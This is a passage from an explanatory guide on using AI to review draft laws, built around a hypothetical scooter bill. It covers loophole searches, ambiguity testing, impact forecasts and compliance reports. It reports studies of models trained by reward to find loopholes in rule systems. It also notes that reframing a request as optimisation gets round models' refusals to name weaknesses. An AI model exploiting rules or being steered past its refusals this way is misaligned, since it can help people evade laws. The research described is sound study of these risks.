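Models did badly at step 4, which is to confirm that a scheme works. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that the scheme had to fail, then asked newer models whether it was at least viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken schemes, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. All three rejected every broken scheme when asked whether it was legally correct, but the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until they did.

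Most schemes proposed in a real search would probably fail. If one in ten is sound, and o3 accepts 35 of every 36 sound schemes and a third of the broken ones, as in the test, only about 24% of the schemes it accepts will be sound. Newer models may do better, but a lawyer should still check every scheme that would lead to a change in the draft.

### Legal zero-days

A zero-day is a software flaw that the developer doesn't know about. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) applies the term to undiscovered flaws in law that would seriously disrupt government or society. To qualify, a flaw must take effect at once, without a court case, and take weeks or months to repair. It must also come to light from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count.

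The main example is section 44(i) of the Australian constitution, which has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members turned out to be citizens of another country under that country's nationality law, often without having known it. The Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The example fits the definition loosely, since the Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat only when the High Court ruled on it. Finding the problem required tracing how one law interacts with another, as finding a loophole does, though it wasn't a loophole because nobody was using the words to defeat their purpose.

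To test whether models can do this, lawyers took real legislation and changed a provision that much of the rest depended on. In one puzzle, they narrowed some definitions in a technical statute. The new wording looked unremarkable, but it legalized conduct the statute was supposed to forbid. The models were given the original law and the altered one, and had to explain what was seriously wrong without using the internet. Another model compared their answers with the lawyers' explanation.

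The best of the six models, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10%. The others were OpenAI's o3 (6.7%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.2%), Claude Sonnet 4 (3.3%), Claude Opus 4 (2.2%) and o4-mini (1.9%). Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to do much better but report no human scores.

The test had only nine puzzles, according to *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026), an account of the version that a journal published in 2026. In four of them, no model found the flaw. In the other five, models found it between 3% and 30% of the time. Repeated attempts would help with those five, since a flaw that a model finds in 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of turning up at least once in 30, but they might not help at all with the other four.

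The six models date from spring 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with current ones. More recently, *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* (Ringe and Folkerts, October 2026) reported using language models to find a substantial number of previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. One example is a July 2026 rule that makes certain documents on occupational diseases confidential. The German constitution requires every regulation to cite the statutory provisions that authorise it, and any part that the cited provisions don't cover is void. The confidentiality rule may be void because the government didn't cite the provision it needed. This is a fault in the enabling power rather than a loophole, and a drafter could have prevented it by adding a citation.

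### Tests with known and planted loopholes

By planting loopholes in a draft, a tester can compare the recall of two tools on the same kind of flaw, or show that a tool misses even simple ones. The tester can plant only what somebody has already thought of, so the test can't measure how many unknown loopholes a tool would find.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real rules and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They planted loopholes in the other 40, half of them in realistic settings and half in fantasy worlds. They then trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, by rewarding it for good results under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Each time it found one, they added a rule against it and continued the training. For comparison, they sampled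 many answers from the same model without this training.

| Share of loopholes found | Real, since closed | Planted, realistic setting | Planted, fantasy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with rewards | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Same model, many answers, no training | 54% | 44% | 61% |

The trained model did better on the real loopholes, but the untrained one did better in the fantasy worlds. Testing only on the fantasy worlds would have led someone to pick the wrong method for real rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues explain that a system with a planted loophole has little left to find once the model has discovered that loophole, whereas real rules have several weak points that interact.

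The 61% may also overstate what the method would find in a new law. News reports and online forums had already described many of the real loopholes, so they may have been in the model's original training data. A single broad answer could also count as several discoveries. For example, in a simulation of airline ticket rules, one plan matched nine of ten known amendments. It included booking a cheaper, longer journey and getting off at the stopover, a trick that travel websites have discussed for years. A fairer test would use only loopholes that became public after the model's training cutoff.

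Models in the study often refused when the researchers asked them outright for weaknesses in realistic rules, but hardly ever refused when asked to get the best result under those rules. In step 3, a reviewer may therefore get more from asking "How could a scooter company pay as little as possible under this bill?" than from asking for loopholes.

### Why a search can't show that none remain

A reviewer can confirm the five-company scheme with one set of facts and two clauses, but would have to rule out every possible arrangement to show that no scheme exists. A solver can do this, but only within a small set of formalised rules. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles built a prototype that searches formalised tax rules for avoidance schemes, and they expect it to find more as they add rules (*Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, 2025). Such a program can't find a scheme like the one in *Summa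 Holdings* until someone adds the rules on retirement accounts.

Businesses also change after a law passes. Two years from now, a company might run an app that lets residents rent out their own scooters, one each. Thousands of scooters could then be on the street without anyone offering 50, so nobody would owe the charge. A reviewer might think of this today, but would not get the idea from any database of current laws or firms.

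Whether a scheme succeeds can also depend on how a court would rule on it. American judges may tax a transaction according to its substance rather than its form, a doctrine that could defeat o1-preview's trust fund scheme. Ringe and Folkerts acknowledge that courts neutralize most exploits this way. But a scheme that would lose in court can still cost a government money for years if nobody audits the people who use it. The reviewer should therefore report doubtful schemes too, and say what a court would have to accept for each one to work.

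### Who searches first

People who want to avoid the law can run the same search. In 2022 Blair-Stanek and colleagues worried that a large accounting or law firm might build Shelter Check before the government did and quietly sell the results to its richest clients. They proposed requiring taxpayers to report any scheme found with AI tools that the public can't use. They have published only five of their 36 schemes but shared all of them with tax officials. Ringe and Folkerts likewise published only flaws they think nobody could use to do serious harm.

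The usual reply is that lawmakers can search for loopholes first. Ringe and Folkerts, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), suggest that lawmakers use advanced AI themselves. Schneier thinks AI hacking of the law is at an early stage but definitely coming. Diakopoulos wants governments to scan existing law as well as new drafts. In *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), Shapiro expects machines to find loopholes before lawyers do, which could help whichever side uses them first.

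For a new bill, the reply is fairly convincing. The drafting office sees the text before anyone else and can close a loophole by changing a sentence, whereas a company can't use the loophole until the bill becomes law. But the government has no such head start with existing law, and with a new bill the head start is temporary. Once the government publishes the bill, companies can search it with the same models and keep searching for as long as the law is in force, and a company needs to find only one scheme that works.

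Closing a loophole can also open another. When Liu, Mou and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds on five rule systems, the model kept finding loopholes throughout, often because the new rule had banned the visible result of a trick without removing what made it work. If the scooter bill counted together only companies "with the same director", the owner would appoint five different directors. The drafting office should therefore repeat the search after every repair and after committee amendments.

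## Testing a draft for ambiguity

A company that locks its parked scooters remotely can get around the Rented Scooter Bill only if "disabled" can mean switched off as well as broken down. The company would argue for "switched off" and a city council for "broken down", and both are ordinary meanings of the word. Such disputes are much easier to prevent while the bill is still a draft.

### Words, sentences and boundaries

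A word can have two meanings. The US Tariff Act of 1883 taxed imported vegetables but not fruit, and an importer of tomatoes pointed out that they are botanically fruit. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court chose the everyday meaning, which makes tomatoes vegetables, so the importer owed the tax.

A sentence can be ambiguous in structure even when each of its words is clear. Under an Alabama statute, the terms of an insurance policy include changes made by any "application which is part of the policy". This could mean that an application counts only if someone has made it part of the policy, or that every application is part of the policy. James Snell, a contractor, installed a trampoline on which a child was later hurt. His insurance application had included a statement that he did not build recreational equipment. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a US federal appeals court, treated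 the application as part of the policy and ruled against Snell.

A term can also lack a sharp boundary, which lawyers call vagueness. Cincinnati once made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), partly because people couldn't know what it banned.

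Clause 4 of the scooter bill has all of these problems: "A provider must remove a scooter left near a school within two hours."

| Words | Possible readings | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "school" | Only schools for children, or universities too, as in American usage | Define "school" |
| "within two hours" | The provider has two hours to remove the scooter, or the duty covers only scooters left in the past two hours | Write "must, within two hours, remove" |
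| "near" | Anything from a few metres to several streets | State a distance, or keep the word on purpose |

A court is unlikely to adopt the odd reading of "within two hours", but moving three words easily rules it out. The word "near" needs more thought.

### Open wording on purpose

Legislators sometimes want a vague term, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Open wording helps people who disagree to pass a law together, because each side can expect its preferred reading to win. It also lets the law adapt to situations that nobody foresaw. However, it leaves more work for whoever has to interpret and enforce the law.

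Lawyers call a fixed limit a rule and an open test a standard. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) illustrates the difference with a spill in a grocery shop. The law sets a standard, requiring the shop to take reasonable care in the circumstances. A rule that gave the shop three minutes to clean up would allow too much time for broken glass by the entrance and too little for a shop with one employee.

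The reviewer therefore has to ask the official whether the government wants the ambiguity. In a negotiated bill, "near" may be a compromise between members who wanted 50 metres and members who wanted 500, and a drafter who replaces it with a number reopens the argument. If a model wrote "near" because the prompt gave no distance, the word doesn't reflect a compromise, though the minister may still decide to keep it.

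That decision should consider who will settle the meaning. Since *Loper Bright*, US judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading, so a legislature that wants an agency to decide what counts as "near" should say so in the statute. The bill currently has no penalties. If the legislature adds them, the drafter should be more careful with vague wording, because US courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague to follow.

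### Measuring agreement on "near a school"

A reviewer can measure how much doubt a term causes. The method is to write several borderline cases, have a group of readers decide each one alone, and count how often they agree. The cases should differ in one fact at a time, so that the reviewer can tell which fact divides the readers. Suppose 20 people decide whether a scooter is "near a school" at five distances from the gate:

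| Distance | Readers who say "near" | Chance that two readers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| 50 metres | 19 of 20 | about 90% |
| 100 metres | 12 of 20 | 52% |
| 200 metres | 5 of 20 | about 63% |
| 500 metres | 0 of 20 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the 20 are typical of all readers. If a share *p* of readers say "near", two readers drawn at random agree when both say yes or both say no:

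*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

At 100 metres, an operator and an inspector looking at the same scooter would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. With two possible answers the figure can't fall below 50%, so 52% is almost the worst possible result.

A group of 20 gives only a rough estimate. Even if 15% of all readers thought 50 metres was not near, the group would have an 18% chance of including no more than one of them.

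The readers should include people who would have to apply the clause, such as scooter collectors and parking inspectors, but nobody who helped to draft it. They should also be allowed to answer "can't decide". *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study of insurance wording in which Waldon and colleagues gave more than 1,300 Americans that option. One example from the study shows how to find a good borderline case. A policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. Whoever wrote it probably assumed that bathtubs contain water, but in the example a sculptor fills one with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. Only 17% of readers said the policy covered this.

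Readers can agree on a meaning the government doesn't want. All 20 readers say that 500 metres is not "near", but the minister may want to clear the whole route that children walk to school. The official should also answer the same cases, so that the reviewer can compare the official's answers with the readers'.

### Replacing "near" with a distance

The drafter could write "within 100 metres of an entrance to a school, measured in a straight line". An inspector could then settle most disputes with a tape measure, and an operator could program the zone into its app. Without "an entrance to" and "measured in a straight line", readers could still disagree about where to start measuring and whether to follow the road.

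The distance limit will sometimes give a silly result. A scooter 101 metres away may block the only crossing that leads to the school, and the operator could leave it there. Another may be 95 metres away on the far side of a canal, where no pupil walks, and the operator would have to send a van to remove it. Companies could also tell customers to park just outside the zone.

A compromise is to write "near a school, which includes anywhere within 100 metres of an entrance". This removes the doubt within 100 metres and lets a court deal with the blocked crossing, but an operator whose scooter is 150 metres away still won't know whether to collect it.

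### Judge Newsom's proposal

Finding 20 people for every doubtful word takes time, while a language model can answer in seconds. Kevin Newsom, one of the judges in Snell's case, argued in a separate opinion that courts should consider asking models what words ordinarily mean. Snell's policy covered "landscaping", and Newsom had spent hours considering whether that included a trampoline set into the ground. Dictionaries didn't settle whether landscaping has to involve plants or serve a decorative purpose. A clerk then asked ChatGPT, which gave a sensible definition and the answer that installing the trampoline could count. The answer from Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, was that it depended on how broadly the word was defined. The court didn't need to decide the question, because of what Snell had written in the application.

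Newsom's main argument is that courts usually give words their ordinary meaning, and models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads. Models are also cheap to use, whereas judges can't survey the public in every case. A judge who consults a model can publish the questions and answers, but judges rarely explain why they picked one dictionary definition over another. Newsom wanted models to supplement dictionaries, not decide cases, and recommended trying several prompts and models and reporting all the results. In a second case in September 2024, about the phrase "physically restrained", he asked models the same question repeatedly to see how the answers varied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024).

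Later research gives this view some support. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in an earlier survey about the word "vehicle" and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and human answers. But the survey covered only one word, and because it was published in 2020, the model may have seen it in training, a risk Kruse discusses. The result may therefore not carry over to a phrase in a new bill, for which no published survey exists.

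One reply to Newsom is that asking for "the" ordinary meaning assumes there is only one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that critics have mostly attacked a different assumption, that a capable model can reliably supply the answer. For a reviewer, the assumption of a single meaning is the bigger problem, because the question can hide the ambiguity the reviewer is looking for. Newsom noticed that ChatGPT mentioned only the sled when asked about "toboggan", which can mean a woolly hat in the American South. For the same reason, Bard's answer about the trampoline would have helped a drafter more than ChatGPT's yes.

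Purushothama and colleagues summarise two other objections from Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026): models don't always give consistent answers, and even a consistent answer may not measure what people understand by a text. Researchers can test both objections.

### Small changes to the question

The tax scholar Jonathan Choi tested consistency by having Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. Choi found that the wording considerably affected several models' answers. But some paraphrases changed the question substantially, so part of the variation may have been justified.

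Purushothama and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. They gave 15 models the 138 insurance cases from the 2023 study and asked about each in nine ways. For example, they asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", then "no or yes", then whether the model agreed that John was not covered. The models reached the same conclusion all nine times in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and case. Some of the questions contained double negatives that confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were consistent only a third of the time.

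The models also matched human readers poorly. Three of them gave the same answer to all 138 cases in the plain yes-or-no version. GPT-4 did best, matching the majority's view in 83% of cases after the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61% of cases. In the bathtub case, GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

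Eric Martínez obtained similar figures for GPT-4 on disputes from real US cases but drew a more favourable conclusion. The model agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, which Martínez considered at least as good as the courts' record. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when.

These results are weak evidence of how consistent current models are. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers chose most of the other models because they had little training beyond predicting text. Some of the instability researchers measure may also come from how they score answers, as Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?*, which didn't study law. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* reworded legal questions in the language of ordinary and distressed people and found that the effect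 varied across three frontier models and was almost zero at its smallest.

In the most relevant newer test, a 2026 follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still didn't track people's judgements well. Repeating a question, as Kent Roe does with Grok, therefore reveals fewer mistakes as models become more consistent.

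### A panel of models

The reviewer could instead give the borderline cases to several different models. Luxi He and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, did something similar in 2025 with rules for chatbots rather than statutes. They adapted 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude, and asked five open models whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was more than 85%.

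Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly, usually reduced their disagreement. Legislatures can do something similar by passing an interpretation Act, which sets general rules for reading other statutes.

He and colleagues also had a model reword five rules to make them clearer. A second model judged the results while playing 12 readers, each with a different method of interpretation. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which here runs from 0 when all the readers agree to 1 when they split evenly:

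−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The 12-to-8 split on "near" scores 0.97, and the 19-to-1 split scores 0.29. One rule's average score fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when its wording changed from "must discourage and oppose" torture and slavery to "must not promote or condone" them.

Seven people checked the new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning, though a lawyer probably would. A chatbot that gives a neutral account of Roman slavery obeys the new rule but arguably breaks the old one, because it doesn't oppose anything. Clause 4 could go wrong in the same way. Rewording it as "An operator must not leave a scooter near a school" might produce more agreement, but customers leave most of the scooters, and operators would no longer have to collect those. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a clearer rule still does what its author intended.

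### Why agreement among models doesn't prove clarity

If five models disagree about a case, the reviewer has a good reason to look at the wording again, but the wording may be unclear to people even when the models agree. Twenty models might agree that 100 metres is not near a school while parents and scooter companies disagree. Patel and colleagues compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable or ideal amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers were broadly within the human range but more alike, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also tended to favour companies and the government, and were closest to those of people who were white, male, older and more educated.

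Models resemble each other partly because they learn from overlapping data by similar methods. This makes a panel of models smaller than it looks. If the answers of any two models have a correlation of *r*, then *n* models give about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, 20 models are worth about two, and adding a thousand more would still leave the figure at two. Letting the models discuss the case is unlikely to help. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models reached agreement more often than the human groups they imitated.

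Models are more useful for finding ambiguous cases than for deciding them. A reviewer could ask one model for the best argument that a scooter 300 metres away is "near a school", and another for the best argument that a scooter 30 metres away is not. If either argument is plausible, that case belongs in the test with human readers.

Even unanimous agreement among human readers can't guarantee how a court will read a draft, because a judge also considers the law's purpose, the surrounding provisions and earlier decisions. In *King v. Burwell*, the court put the statute's purpose above the most natural reading of a phrase. A model can discuss a transaction's purpose if someone asks, so Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026) goes too far in arguing that AI cannot recognise the doctrines that let tax courts look past a transaction's form to its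 purpose. But the facts that reveal that purpose don't exist yet when a drafter tests the bill.

Precedent can bind courts to a meaning that few readers would choose. Newsom thought that the Alabama insurance statute, which has no comma before "which is part of the policy", covers only applications that are part of the policy. Twenty careful readers might all have agreed with him, but Alabama's supreme court had already read the statute the other way. Newsom wrote that the federal court was "stuck with that interpretation, even if erroneous".

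## Judging predictions of a law's effects

The explanatory note to the Rented Scooter Bill predicts that the bill will lead to 30% fewer injuries. A court can't settle that prediction the way it can settle what "near a school" means, and nobody will know whether it was right until the bill has been in force for a year or more, and perhaps not even then. But a reviewer can check much of the reasoning beforehand by breaking it into the parts that an impact assessment should set out.

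### The parts of a forecast

The note gives no reasoning for the 30%. Suppose the official asks the model for some. It replies that the capital has 200 scooter injuries a year, that three-quarters of them involve scooters left on footways, and that the bill will reduce the number of scooters left there by 40%. The predicted fall is then

0.75 × 0.40 = 30%,

or 60 injuries a year. At $5,000 per injury, the saving is $300,000.

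| Part | Claim | What a reviewer can check now | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 injuries a year without the bill | Last year's hospital records | Whether next year would have been the same |
| Change in behaviour | 40% fewer scooters on footways | Whether the figure has a source, and whether the source concerns a similar law | What customers and companies will do |
| Size of effect | Three-quarters of injuries involve those scooters | A sample of accident reports | Whether injuries fall in step with scooters |
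| Money value | $5,000 per injury | Whether official guidance uses this value | How much avoiding pain is worth, which events can't settle |
| Sums | 60 injuries, $300,000 | The arithmetic | Nothing |

The model may have generated the 40% and the three-quarters because they multiply to 30%, so a plausible calculation is not evidence that the prediction is right. The reviewer needs a real source for each figure. The 40% is the weaker one, because companies may split their fleets to escape the bill. If the true figure is 20%, the bill would prevent only 30 injuries.

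An analyst who used a computer model should hand over the code. The reviewer can then set the change in behaviour to zero and see whether the predicted benefit disappears, as it should. Another common mistake would be to count the $40 charge as a cost to society. The vans that collect the scooters are a real cost, but the charge only transfers money from operators to the government.

The baseline stays partly hypothetical even after the law takes effect. An analyst can then observe the world with the regulation, but still has to estimate what would have happened without it (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, 1999).

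### Official review of assessments

The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (2026), an independent body that advises the government, rates departments' assessments green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit for purpose). It judges the evidence and analysis, not the policy. For a green rating, a department must explain why the government needs to act, consider alternatives and support its preferred option with evidence. The scooter bill would probably be rated red before anyone checked the 30% figure, because nobody has considered an alternative such as painted parking bays.

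Review improves the documents. Of 122 assessments since 2023, 70% were rated green on first submission and 95% by the end, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026). But a good document can still contain a wrong prediction. Harrington and Morgenstern, in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, treat the quality of the document and the accuracy of its predictions as separate tests. The committee's colour ratings measure only the first. The committee also grades each department's plan for monitoring the results, but that grade doesn't affect the colour, so a department can get a green rating without a good way of finding out whether its predictions were right. The committee graded 16% of the plans weak or very weak.

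In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews agencies' cost-benefit analyses. *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation* (Kay and Migueis, 2025) reports that the office's guidance dates from 2003 because the government withdrew a 2023 version. It also describes a 2025 executive order that required the year's new and repealed regulations to have a total cost well below zero. Such a target gives agencies a reason to estimate low costs for new rules and high savings from repealed ones, so a reviewer should check both estimates.

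### How accurate past forecasts were

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson looked for regulations with both an official cost forecast and a detailed later study. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within its stated error range or, if the forecast was a single number, within 25% of it. The published version of their study (2000) covers 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety.

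*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), by the US Office of Management and Budget, made a similar comparison for 47 federal rules. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2017) found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits in 34 comparisons from nine case studies. *Presume Much*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the split for the benefits.

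| Source | Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | Total cost | 11 (accurate or unclear) | 14 | 3 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Cost | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Benefit | 18 | 19 | 2 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Benefit divided by cost | 11 | 22 | 14 |
| Cato Institute, on Morgenstern's case studies | Benefit | 6 | 10 | 6 |

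Individual errors could be large. In a 1980 study that Harrington and colleagues cite, the US Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts of industry's spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high. In another case, officials set a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle after an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers destroyed three after finding ways to reduce the contamination.

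Costs were lower than predicted for both good and bad reasons. Power stations' equipment for removing sulphur dioxide captured about 95% of the gas, compared with the 80–85% analysts had assumed. Steelmakers spent far less than predicted on a 1976 safety standard for coke ovens, but mainly because many didn't fully comply, so workers also got less protection. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution were more accurate than forecasts of the total cost. For the two main US agencies in the study, the per-unit forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low.

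A majority of overestimates doesn't prove that forecasters are biased. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of costing $10 million and a 10% chance of costing $110 million. The correct average forecast is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = $20 million,

which will turn out too high nine times out of ten.

The samples are also far from random. The budget office called its 47 rules a convenience sample. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version of Harrington's study used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, which are rare in US regulation, and agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight. The results are still a good reason to ask whether the scooter bill would be worth passing if it prevented half as many injuries as predicted, because the predictions in these studies came from professional analysts, whereas the 30% came from a model that cited no evidence.

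### Why governments rarely look back

Few regulations could enter these samples because few are studied later. Agencies gain little from such studies, and the results may embarrass them. Gibson and Kenche (2023), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives*, add that governments give regulation less attention and fewer resources than tax and spending. Existing studies can also leave gaps. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed research on 13 major US environmental rules and found that most of it covered how companies had complied, but only some covered elements of the cost per unit.

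Even when the law requires a review, departments often don't complete it on time. Many British regulations require the department to review them within five years. A review should compare actual costs and benefits with the forecast and explain the differences, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC Case Histories* (2025). But departments completed only 40% of reviews on time in 2021, according to the committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025). The backlog fell from over 80 in April 2025 to 47 that December and was still 47 in May 2026, according to its *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). In November the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) reported that departments were still failing to meet the obligation.

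### Would anyone notice 30% fewer injuries?

Suppose the bill passes and injuries in the capital fall from 200 to 140 a year. Accident counts vary by chance even when the underlying risk stays the same. If the accidents are independent, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, or 14 for a count of 200. The difference between two years' counts varies by about

√(200 + 140) ≈ 18.

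A fall of 60 is more than three times that. Chance alone would produce one this large less than once in 1,000 tries.

In a small town, the same 30% would be a fall from 10 injuries a year to 7. A count of 10 varies by about 3 from year to year, and a fall of 3 or more would occur by chance roughly 30% of the time, so the mayor couldn't tell whether the law had worked. The town would need about eight years of records before the law and eight after it to distinguish the fall from chance, and much else would have changed by then.

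The capital can rule out chance, but the bill may not be the cause. A wet summer could have kept riders at home, or a large operator could have gone bankrupt. Suppose injuries in a similar city without the law fell from 200 to 170 in the same year. The best estimate of the law's effect is then 60 − 30 = 30 injuries, half of what the note promised. This comparison is fairer but also less precise, because it uses four counts instead of two:

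√(200 + 140 + 200 + 170) ≈ 27.

An effect of 30 is now barely larger than the typical variation, so even the capital needs more years or more cities for comparison.

More detailed data can help separate a law's effects from other changes. In June 2019, England banned most fees that letting agents charged tenants, shortly before the pandemic and a rise in interest rates disrupted the rental market. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How do you know if a regulation worked?* (2026) describes how the economists Jan David Bakker and Nikhil Datta used records of individual lettings to isolate the ban's effect. They estimated that tenants saved £376, while landlords lost £74 and agents lost £288. If all three figures are per letting, the net gain was only £14, and the rest of the tenants' saving was a transfer from landlords and agents. In a comment under the article, Maureen Treadwell objected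 that landlords may pass on costs only later, such as when a tenancy is renewed, and that an analysis that ignores timing can give a precise but misleading answer.

### Using AI to forecast or review

Language models can supply each part of an assessment, but the parts need different tests. Calculating what a household would owe under a new tax gives a definite answer, and GPT-6 did well at turning tax forms into code for this calculation. The calculation still assumes the household doesn't change its behaviour.

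To predict behaviour, an analyst can ask a model to play a thousand residents and count how many would park elsewhere. The evidence for such simulated populations in legal research is mixed. In one study, GPT-4o reproduced the results of a survey about the word "vehicle", but in another, models' answers about reasonable behaviour varied less than people's. Both studies compared models only with what people said. A forecaster needs a comparison with what people did after a law changed, using laws whose effects became known after the model's training ended.

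The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025) has tried using AI to review assessments. It found the tools useful for searching hundreds of its past opinions and for drafting routine text. The tools could check whether an assessment followed the Treasury's method, but couldn't judge whether its assumptions were defensible for a given policy. The committee also struggled to write a suitably critical prompt. One version objected to everything and a more lenient one missed real gaps, the usual trade-off between precision and recall. The committee named no model and gave no error rates, and the tools have improved in the year since. It compared the drafts with its own experts' judgement, not with what later happened.

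The committee has considered letting departments get AI feedback before they submit an assessment. It worries that departments, or the models they use, might learn what the committee likes to read, and that more assessments could then get a green rating without becoming more accurate.

### Writing a law so that someone can measure it

A drafter can make a law's effects much easier to measure by having it start in some places before others, chosen by lot. Suppose the country has 40 similar towns, each with about 10 scooter injuries a year. If the bill starts in all of them at once, no single town's count will show whether it worked, and there will be no towns without the law for comparison. If the minister instead draws 20 towns by lot to start first, and the forecast is right, those towns will have about 140 injuries in the first year and the other 20 about 200. This difference is as clear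 as the fall in the capital, and a wet summer would not explain it because it would affect both groups.

Kay and Migueis describe several real examples of this approach. US regulators introduced decimal share prices in stages in 2000, which let researchers measure the effect on trading costs. Staged introduction mainly reveals short-term effects, because the comparison group soon comes under the same rule. Companies may also change their behaviour before the rule applies to them. A scooter operator, for example, might move its fleet from the first 20 towns to the others, which would raise injuries in the other towns and make the law look better than it is.

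A pilot applies a rule to a few places or firms for a limited time, so a failure does less damage. A pilot is less informative if the participants volunteer, since the most willing towns may already be the best organised. A size threshold such as the bill's 50 scooters creates a comparison group, though firms that stay at 49 on purpose will distort the comparison.

The counting method also has to stay the same. The US Census Bureau changed its health insurance survey just as the Affordable Care Act took effect, which made the law's effects much harder to measure. If hospitals begin to record scooter injuries separately on the day the bill takes effect, the count may rise even as the streets become safer. For about a year, hospitals should count both the old way and the new way.

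Measurement matters only if somebody acts on it. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many reviews that made a well-supported case for changing a regulation, after which the department did nothing. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would at least force a decision. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, has proposed automatically revoking any regulation that a department hasn't reviewed within a period such as five years. The danger is that a useful rule disappears because an official missed a deadline, and with 47 reviews overdue this could happen often. For the scooter bill, the drafter could write:

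> **7.** This Act ends five years after it starts, unless both Houses vote to renew it. The minister must first publish a report comparing injuries with the forecast. If the report is late, the Act continues for one more year.

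## Checking AI-written compliance analyses

Suppose the Rented Scooter Bill passes, and clause 4 requires an operator to remove, within two hours, any scooter left within 100 metres of a school entrance. An operator with 1,000 scooters asks a language model to write a report on whether it complies. A person or program doing this work has to find the rules that apply, turn each one into a testable requirement, collect facts about the fleet, and compare them with the requirements.

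| Step | For the scooter fleet | An error that nobody would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules | The new Act, and section 40(2) of the Road Vehicles Act | The report omits section 40(2) because it is in a different Act |
| Make them testable | Removal time minus parking time must not exceed two hours | The clock starts when somebody complains, not when the customer parks |
| Collect the facts | Location records and a list of schools | The list lacks a school that opened in September |
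| Compare | Test every scooter left near a school | The program reads a blank removal time as zero hours and passes the scooter |

Each of these errors can produce the conclusion that the operator complies. The operator was hoping for that answer and has little reason to question it.

### How a program checks a building

Researchers have worked on automatic checks of building designs for about 50 years, according to *Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking*. Alnuzha and Bloch (2025) reviewed the field and found that people still do most of the checking by hand.

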